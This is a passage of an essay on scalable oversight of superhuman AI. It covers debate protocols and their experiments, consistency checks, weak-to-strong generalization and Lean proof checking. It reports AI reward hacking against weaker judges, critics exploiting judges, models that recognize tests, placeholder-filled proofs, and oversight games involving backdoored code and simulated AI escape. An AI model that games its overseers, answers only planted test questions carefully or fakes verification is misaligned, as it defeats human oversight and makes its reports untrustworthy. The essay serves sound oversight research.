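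In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. As a group, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved. The largest gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The group did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3, and worse on 2.

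Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since four people are a very small sample. Some of the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves, although top players do that anyway. Even so, the study shows that the best human players could probably learn something from a system that had long surpassed them, which nobody has managed with the 262-move endgame.

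The study worked partly because it was limited to concepts that could be represented as a single, simple pattern and taught with a handful of examples. Its students were also already as close to AlphaZero's level as people can get. An arbiter's reasons might involve hundreds of considerations that depend on one another, and no one is as expert at writing constitutions as those students were at chess.

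Chess also has a clear winner, so AlphaZero's results had already shown how strong it was. That made it reasonable for the researchers to mark a puzzle as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The scores therefore measure how well the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero. The assembly has no such results for its system. If its members studied a hundred of the system's recommendations and learned to predict the next ten, they would know more about how the system judges, but not whether it judges well.

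Learning a concept would still be useful to the members, because they could apply it to cases they understand and see whether it gives sensible results. This would let them check part of the system's judgment, at least for the concepts they could learn.

### What a short explanation leaves out

The concepts that people can learn may not be the ones that make a system better than people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different AI model that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human ideas, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in the model's early layers of processing, but with 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

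One of AlphaZero's puzzles shows how an accurate explanation can miss what matters. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The only difference was that Black's pawn had advanced one square. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn has advanced but lost if it hasn't.

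A coach could correctly explain AlphaZero's move by saying that it creates a weakness near Black's king, a general idea every grandmaster already knows. But this explanation leaves out the queen sacrifice that makes this particular weakness worth creating. Schut and colleagues had the same trouble describing AlphaZero's concepts, and acknowledge that the concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them.

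Some good decisions have short explanations, and even the Riemann proof turned out to have a far shorter version. But no program can check that a shortened argument about a constitution leaves out nothing essential, as one can for a formal proof. Where the system's reasoning is incomprehensible rather than just opaque, people will have to rely on a shortened version.

The system might, for example, justify letting laws lapse after twenty-five years by telling the assembly that old laws outlive their purpose and that legislators rarely repeal them unless they have to. Every member could follow that explanation and confirm that it was true, but it would support ten years or forty equally well. If twenty-five years is best because of how thousands of small effects add up, the explanation leaves out everything that would show the system had chosen well.

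## Letting two AI systems argue before a human judge

A second AI system might notice what a short explanation leaves out, and would have a reason to point it out if it gained by proving the first system wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using such contests to train and supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

### How a debate works

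Two AI systems receive the same question. Each states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements, up to a set limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and during training each system learns to do whatever wins. Neither has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer.

Irving and colleagues imagine a human judge asking two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede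 that Bali is better than Alaska.

A debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both sides always choose their strongest reply, the debate's result is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, the final score of a Go game between two professionals gives an amateur some idea of who is better, even if the amateur couldn't judge any single move.

The judge may have very little to check. Suppose the assembly wants to know how many of the country's 8,192 statutes protect a minority, because under the twenty-five-year rule each of those protections would have to win renewal. Alice says 512. Bob thinks this is wrong, so she splits her count in two, he says which half is wrong, and they repeat the process:

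- Statutes 1 to 8,192: 512
  - Statutes 1 to 4,096: 300
  - Statutes 4,097 to 8,192: 212 (Bob disputes this)
    - Statutes 4,097 to 6,144: 90
    - Statutes 6,145 to 8,192: 122 (Bob disputes this)

If 212 is wrong, at least one of the two numbers below it must be wrong too. After 13 splits, Alice and Bob are arguing about a single statute, which the judge can read. The judge has checked 13 additions and one statute instead of 8,192 statutes. If Bob knows the true counts, he can always steer the argument to a statute Alice has misdescribed when her total is false, but not when it is true. Alice therefore does best by giving the true total at the start. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers.

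### What the theorem promises

To find out how far this method could go, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They modeled the human judge as a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

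On its own, this judge can solve only the problems in a class called P. If one AI system proposes solutions for it to check, it can also handle NP, which contains problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a sudoku. With two systems debating over a polynomial number of rounds, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both players play perfectly.

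The proof is short because every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a game of this kind. Let q be the question, let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the statements in the debate, and let H be the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning yes. The right answer is yes exactly when

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that for every x₄ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) = 1

Alice argues for yes and chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, while Bob chooses the rest. The formula is therefore true exactly when Alice has a winning reply to every choice Bob could make. If both play perfectly, she wins exactly when the answer is yes.

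In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of the debate the judge needs to read. Suppose Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation with s simple steps, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs, which take up at most log₂ s + 3 bits in total. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits.

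These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best thing to say, and that the judge makes no mistakes on the last step. The debaters have to be rivals, because if they share an aim, Bob may let Alice's lies pass. They should also be about equally able, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. Training one model to play both sides makes them equal, but both sides will then share most of that model's errors. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real people and AI systems.

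### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob could refute the false count of statutes because he knew which half was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which he wouldn't know. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Bob runs a quick standard test that shows the number has factors without finding them. Alice then divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, and that could take too long on any realistic computer. He has to guess a range, which Alice then splits, and by the end they are almost certainly arguing about a range that contains no factor, so Alice wins even though they both know her original claim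 is false.

Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor the number. But in 2020 Beth Barnes and colleagues found that when people debated physics problems, the dishonest side could often build an obfuscated argument too, a long one with a fatal flaw that an equally skilled opponent couldn't locate.

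The judge then sees a long argument in which every step she checks holds up, and a critic who insists that something in it must be wrong. She would see the same thing if the argument were correct and the critic were dishonest. If one step in 1,000 is false and she checks one at random, she has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one AI, Alice, writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. The other AI, Bob, goes through all of it and names a wrong step, and people check only that one. The honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the steps have definite answers, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

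Their method also allows for steps that are matters of opinion. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and she leaves out one study because she thinks its methods are flawed. She has to predict what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects, a group of people look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to her prediction.

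The drawback is that the method needs a complete argument that people could check, given enough time, and that is short enough for Alice to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems may reach conclusions that have no such argument. If the assembly's system is incomprehensible rather than just opaque, its conclusion in favor of twenty-five years may be one of them. The system might also rely on patterns from a great many cases, as an experienced doctor does, and have no chain of steps to offer.

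### Arguments that survive a few errors

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of her ten subclaims is false, neither of them knows which, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice chooses to argue about is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and by about one point if she uses the same kind of argument again in the next round. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

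Alice can also lose with a correct argument if it depends on every detail being right, because Bob can give low probabilities to many of her subclaims. The method therefore works only for *stable* arguments. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is stable if the chance of this overturning the conclusion is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their original definition of stability in July 2026.)

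Suppose a claim counts as true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, a single wrong study would overturn it, so ρ is 50. For a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 1,000.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules that work for the same kind of argument. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, and wins, or picks one of her subclaims at random for further debate. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of studies support her, when no more than half do. She must then be wrong about at least a quarter of the studies she counts on her side, so a random choice among them will catch her at least a quarter of the time.

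If each of 99 studies depends on 99 claims, and each of those on 99 more, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the lowest level. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her, while checking everything would mean examining about 970,000 claims. This method gives the honest side a winning strategy on each question, so it suits an assembly with only one question to settle better than the earlier method, which guaranteed good results only on average over many questions.

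Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking people questions. A correct but fragile argument may therefore be impossible to verify through any debate. If twenty-five years is better than thirty because thousands of small effects almost cancel out, the case for it resembles the 50 studies out of 99, and the assembly's debate would have to reject it. A less precise claim, such as that laws should lapse at some point, might have a much more stable argument.

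### Experiments with hidden information

The earliest test used images of handwritten digits instead of language. Irving and colleagues showed each image to two programs but not to the program that judged them. One program had to name the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels chosen at random. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. Neither side could lie about the pixels, which probably helped the honest side a lot.

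Most of the early experiments with people used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges one or two rounds of arguments written by people on opposing sides, and found no significant improvement in accuracy. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues got better results with skilled human debaters who had read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't show the same advantage.

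AI debaters did much better a year later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had strong models argue about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker AI judges answered 76% correctly after a debate and 48% without one. The judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

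Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. AI judges still did better with debate than with consultancy. But debate was no longer reliably better than having the judge answer without help, and it could make judges less accurate if they were much weaker than the debaters.

Researchers hid the story to imitate a gap in ability, since AI systems in those years weren't much better than people at most tasks. But a judge who lacks information needs different help from one who lacks ability. A judge who hasn't read a story can understand a quotation from it as well as anyone, so one good quotation may settle the question. The assembly's members can already read every document the system used, so they need help with the reasoning, which a quotation doesn't provide.

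### Judges who already have an opinion

More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on contested claims, with both mainstream and skeptical judges. Debate did better than consultancy, but human judges gained less than in a later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

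Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners, and wrote a true and a false statement about each of 100 related questions. Human judges picked the statement they believed. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words, and picked again. About half the judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic. The researchers ran the same debates before AI judges, here without giving them any opinion in advance:

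| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but they became more confident. This is a warning for the assembly, since listening to a single AI adviser is a form of consultancy.

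The improvement for human judges is less impressive than it looks. They gave 53 right answers out of 92 after the debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. They had also started below 50%, so a debate that only made them doubt their first answer would have raised their accuracy somewhat.

Combining several judges' votes gave better results. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, groups went from 45.8% right before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In the pooled results, judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident.

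Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This would explain why the human judges improved and most of the AI judges didn't, since the models had probably learned the relevant facts in training. If so, the study resembles the hidden-story experiments more than it first seems to. Its human judges could have looked up the answers, and they could understand everything in the debates.

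A debater also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found no benefit on code and logic problems when the critic had no such advantage. But too large an advantage may also be a problem. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight, each set up as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

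### Whether the truth has the advantage

Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," though they say whether this is true depends on the setting. Obfuscated arguments are one exception, because they can be easy to make and practically impossible to refute. The opposite problem, a critic defeating a true claim, has appeared in experiments that trained models to win debates.

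Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve math problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to criticize solutions as well, and showed the judge the solution and the criticism. The judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers that were actually correct.

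In early trials, however, the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every time. The model was probably solving most of the problems correctly, so in many of these wins the critic must have talked the judge out of a right answer. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, the model's accuracy improved but its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

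The researchers could see that the critic was exploiting the judge because they had the answers to the math problems. The assembly has no answers to check against. Its members would have reason to be suspicious if one side won nearly every debate, but a more even contest could still favor the wrong side.

Carro and colleagues found that the truth's advantage can also depend on the makeup of the judging panel. In one experiment, they told some AI judges to start with a true belief and others with a false one, then had panels of seven discuss the debate. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The researchers had also given the judges in these mixed panels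 different personal backgrounds, so the variety of models or of backgrounds could explain the change.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate needs a very capable judge, and proposes that the systems instead work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge can check. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) introduces a way to measure how much a procedure favors systems that tell the truth over ones that deceive. Measuring judges' accuracy alone isn't enough, because they can be right most of the time under a procedure that still gives a system little reason to be honest.

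### Debating which values to make permanent

All these experiments used questions with right answers, but the assembly's question is partly about values. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on every effect of the twenty-five-year rule, but Alice thinks keeping laws up to date matters more than the security of minorities, and Bob thinks the opposite. When they argued about the number of statutes, they narrowed the dispute to a single statute that the judge could read. Splitting this disagreement only produces smaller questions about values, which the judge has to answer from her own sense of what matters. For example, she might have to decide whether repealing 300 outdated laws is worth making 50,000 people insecure for a year.

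In the mathematical work on debate, the human's judgment on the last step is correct by definition. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people sometimes judge that step wrongly. If the judge gives minorities too little weight, both debaters will learn to argue for what she already thinks, and perfect play will lead to her mistake. Irving and colleagues raise this worry when they ask whether people can be argued out of mistaken moral views.

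Debate can sometimes correct a judge's moral mistake. A judge in 1800 might have opposed votes for women because she believed that women couldn't understand politics. An honest debater could have shown her that this was false and pointed out that she accepted the votes of many men who knew less about politics than she did. An honest debater has some advantage when a moral mistake depends on a false belief or an inconsistency. But if someone knows all the facts and consistently gives one group's interests too little weight, the debater may have nothing to refute.

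In a 2025 study of subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their own beliefs. If this also holds for constitutional values, a debate between two copies of the arbiter would favor whichever side the arbiter already preferred, so it would not be an independent second opinion.

Debate also follows one line of argument, while a judgment about values has to weigh many considerations together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one side could summarize how the considerations balance and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works well if the considerations simply add up, but Irving and colleagues are less sure about other cases, such as when the importance of one value depends on how well a rule protects another.

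Permanence makes some claims easier to attack, whether or not they are true. To refute the claim that a rule should stand forever, Bob needs only one believable future in which the rule does great harm, and over two centuries he will have many to choose from. But if Alice claims that the country should entrench nothing, Bob can describe a future majority that abolishes every protection minorities have. Whoever has to defend a claim about the next two centuries is likely to lose, so the result may depend mostly on what the assembly will do if neither side makes its case.

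A fragile argument for entrenching the rule would fail in prover-estimator debate. Rejecting it is cautious if the constitution then stays open to amendment, because a later assembly can still adopt the rule. But it also brings back the danger of losing a good rule that nobody entrenched.

The assembly could test debate on its own members before relying on it. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing a subject on which people's first answers tend to be biased and checking whether longer debates reduce that bias. For questions of fact, the members could count how many of them reached the right answer, as Carro and colleagues did. For a question about permanent values, they have no agreed answer, so they could learn whether debate changed their minds but not whether it improved their judgment.

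## Checking the part of the work that humans can check

The assembly can't score the system's answer about permanent values, but it can score the system on other questions and draw a conclusion from the results. Croesus, who ruled Lydia in the sixth century BC, tested oracles this way. The Greek historian Herodotus, in *Herodotus, Selections, Part I*, relates that Croesus wanted to know whether to attack Persia and first needed to decide which oracle to believe. He sent messengers to seven of them, with orders to ask, on the hundredth day after leaving, what the king was doing. On that day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron, because he thought nobody could guess it. The priestess at Delphi described the smell of tortoise and lamb cooking in bronze.

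Croesus sent Delphi a fortune in gold and asked whether to go to war with the Persians. The priestess answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He went to war and destroyed his own empire. When he complained, she replied that he should have asked which empire the god meant.

A *proxy check* is a test of something people can verify, used as evidence about something they can't. Anyone who relies on one assumes that a source that is right about the first will also be right about the second, and that people will understand its answer well enough to act on it. Either assumption can fail. Knowing what is in a distant pot may have nothing to do with foreseeing wars, although in Herodotus's story Delphi was right about both. Croesus misread the answer. He had asked whether to go to war, received a forecast, and treated it as advice. The assembly could make a similar mistake if the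 twenty-five-year rule were best only for a country that lets AI systems draft its renewals, and the members overlooked that condition.

### Questions with known answers

Airport security software sometimes adds the image of a gun to the X-ray of an ordinary suitcase, to see whether the screener notices. The assembly could test its system in the same way. Suppose the members ask it 300 questions in random order, including 30 whose answers they already know. If the system gets 10% of such questions wrong, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of making at least one mistake on the 30. And if it can't tell which answers the members will check, it can't save its best work for those.

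Forecasting researchers test models on questions about events that happened after the models' training data end. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The forecaster could search only for news articles published before each question. Its Brier score was 0.152 (lower is better), well below the 0.25 that constant 50% forecasts would score, so its forecasts contained some information about the following weeks and months.

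Suitable questions about the distant future are much harder to find. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that outsiders often don't know what a model was trained on, and that some kinds of question have no useful past cases, as was true of pandemics before 2020. The assembly would have both problems. It could ask how the constitutions of 1800 turned out, but any system trained on history books could recall the answer. The system can't have been trained on events of the last few months, but those reveal little about how a rule performs over two centuries.

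The planted questions also have to resemble the others. A screener who spots every fake gun may still miss a kind of weapon that the software never shows. The assembly can plant only questions that people know how to answer, but it is consulting the system about a question they don't know how to answer. Some models can recognize tests, and a system that could pick out the 30 planted questions might answer only those carefully.

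### Contradictions that anyone can see

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The examiner separately asks the system questions whose true answers must be consistent with each other, then checks whether the system's answers are consistent. For example, a system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the examiner can't tell which.

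Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, evaluates positions consistently. In a position without pawns or castling, turning the board around changes nothing, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), it changed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%). In another position, taken from a master-level game, the program recommended a move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. Once Black had made that move, its estimate fell to 0%, an inconsistency that even a beginner can see.

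Fluri and colleagues found that such failures became rarer as the program got stronger, but only slowly. Letting it search eight times as many positions cut the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They found up to nine times as many failures when they evolved positions to provoke contradictions as when they sampled positions at random.

The method also works for decisions. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. People can see that this is a mistake without having a theory of who should get bail.

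The assembly could ask for the probability that a particular protection will lapse within 50 years, and within 100 years. The second figure can't be lower than the first. The assembly could also describe the country again in different words and see whether the system still recommends twenty-five years. But some forecasts affect what they forecast. If the system predicted that legislators would take renewals seriously, they might do so, and if it predicted that they wouldn't, they might not bother. Either prediction could come true, so a difference between them wouldn't prove a mistake. Fluri and colleagues say that their method doesn't yet handle such cases.

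A system that passes all these checks may still be wrong, even if it hasn't tried to deceive anyone. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question gives consistent probabilities for an event happening and not happening, and for two wordings of the same question. Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They measured inconsistency by how much money someone could win without risk by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, it should be willing to sell a bet against each party for 40 cents that pays a dollar if that party loses. Someone who buys both bets pays 80 cents and gets back at least a dollar, because at least one party must lose.

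Among the forecasters tested, the more consistent ones were usually more accurate. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. Some checks tracked accuracy much more closely than others. Of the three checks that used conditional probabilities (the chance of one event if another happens), two had correlations of 0.69 to 0.92 with accuracy, while the third's ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. Checking whether the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100% was useful on one set of questions and misleading on the other. Part of the overall correlation arises because better models do better at everything.

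A result from medicine is less encouraging. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something that met a condition, such as an example of a concept, and then to judge whether it did. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had identified. This may be because a model with a firm but mistaken idea of a disease applies it both when producing the work and when judging it.

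Developers can also remove contradictions without making a system any wiser. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1's forecasts still contradicted one another. When the researchers asked a language model to make the forecasts consistent, every contradiction disappeared, but the Brier score got 4% worse. A model they trained to read the forecaster's written reasoning before adjusting the forecasts removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%. Without that reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. The added accuracy therefore came mostly from re-examining the reasons, which the assembly's members can't do when they can't follow the reasons.

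### A weak supervisor and a strong student

People could also try to train a system to judge well even where they can't. They would grade its answers as best they could and hope that it learned the standard they meant to apply rather than their mistakes. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with two AI models, using a weak one in place of the human supervisor. They trained a GPT-4-level model on answers from a GPT-2-level model, many of which were wrong. The strong model did better than its teacher, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that it recovered a substantial part of the gap between them.

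Researchers measure this with the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of the same student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75%, and the student would have got 80% after training on correct answers, then the student gained 15 of a possible 20 percentage points, a score of 0.75. A student that only imitates its teacher scores 0.

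The student can do better than the teacher because it knows a lot from its earlier training. If the teacher's mistakes look random to the student, it may learn the pattern behind the correct answers. But if the teacher always errs in the same direction, the mistake is part of the pattern. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the student improves at first and then levels off at a limit set by the teacher's bias. Experiments have also shown that too many examples from the weak teacher can eventually wipe out the gain. So if people consistently give minorities too little weight when they grade a system's answers, a very capable student may learn to do the same.

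By April 2026, AI systems were themselves improving these methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning existing methods by hand on the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97 of it.

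The agents reached that figure with help that no one could give them in the assembly's case. They could submit their predictions as often as they liked, and each time a program compared them with the correct answers and returned a score. Although the weak teacher trained the student, the agents chose among training methods using scores based on the correct answers. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they applied the method badly.

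A weak supervisor has a harder job when the strong system is working against it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated language models on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated how often the overseer in each of four games would succeed against a system 400 points stronger. A chess player with that advantage can expect to win about 91% of the game points.

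| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

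These estimates already account for overseeing in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed, and a chain of five stages that each work 90% of the time works only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game and found that success still usually fell as the gap grew. The games are simple, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had to tell them to be deceptive, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular arbiter. How fast oversight gets harder also depends on the task. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker much more than the overseer, while in debate it helped only the judge.

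### What a proof checker guarantees

In one field, mathematics, a weak supervisor can check a strong system perfectly. Lean, the program that checked November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, can't do research mathematics, but nobody could have slipped a false step past it just by being cleverer. A proof in Lean consists of steps so small that a program can test each one against fixed rules. The part of Lean that does the final testing is short enough for experts to examine line by line. If that part accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and the basic axioms of mathematics, no matter who wrote the proof, how long it is, or whether its author was trying to deceive anyone.

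But Lean can't tell whether the theorem says what people think it says. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, and states that whenever this function equals zero at a number s, either s is a negative even number or its real part is exactly one half. The best-known formula for the function is

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This formula works only if the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have long known that the function is never zero there. A formal statement covering only those numbers would be true and easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof, but the statement would have nothing to do with the famous problem.

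Somebody therefore has to read the statement. In this case that is a small job compared with reading millions of lines of proof, because the statement takes only a few lines, plus the definitions they depend on. Lean's main library has included a version of the statement for years, so mathematicians had plenty of time to look for mistakes before any proof existed.

Park describes what can happen when people skip this step. One team asked an automated system to rewrite the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in Lean. The proof needed a lot of number theory that Lean's libraries didn't contain, and the system filled the gaps with placeholders, which Lean accepted even though they proved nothing. Another team finished a version that assumed the two deepest results the argument relies on. Its theorem states both assumptions openly, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof would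 think it established more than it did.

Park proposes that AI systems involved in serious decisions should have to put their most important claims into a form that a machine can check. This would suit some political claims, such as the claim that a draft constitution never requires two incompatible things at once. It would also suit theorems about the limits of voting systems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of turning voters' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking satisfies a short list of conditions that all look reasonable. A machine can check this theorem, but that doesn't settle which condition a country should give up.

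Suppose the assembly worries that statutes will lapse because legislators run out of time. If the country has 8,192 statutes and spreads their expiry dates evenly over twenty-five years, about 328 come up each year. The system could prove that if the legislature can renew 328 statutes a year, none will lapse for lack of time. The proof has to assume that the legislature can do this, because that depends on the legislators. The word "renew" also needs a definition. If a statute counts as renewed once a majority has voted for it, the theorem also holds for a legislature that passes all 328 without reading them.

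Moral terms are even harder to define. A country that never gave minorities any protections would satisfy the guarantee "No minority ever loses a protection it has." The members could add conditions to rule this out, but each one would force them to decide what they mean by security and how much of it is enough. Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means without having a proof of it. The assembly would first have to reach that kind of agreement about values, which would settle much of what it wanted to ask the system.

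### When the system learns the check

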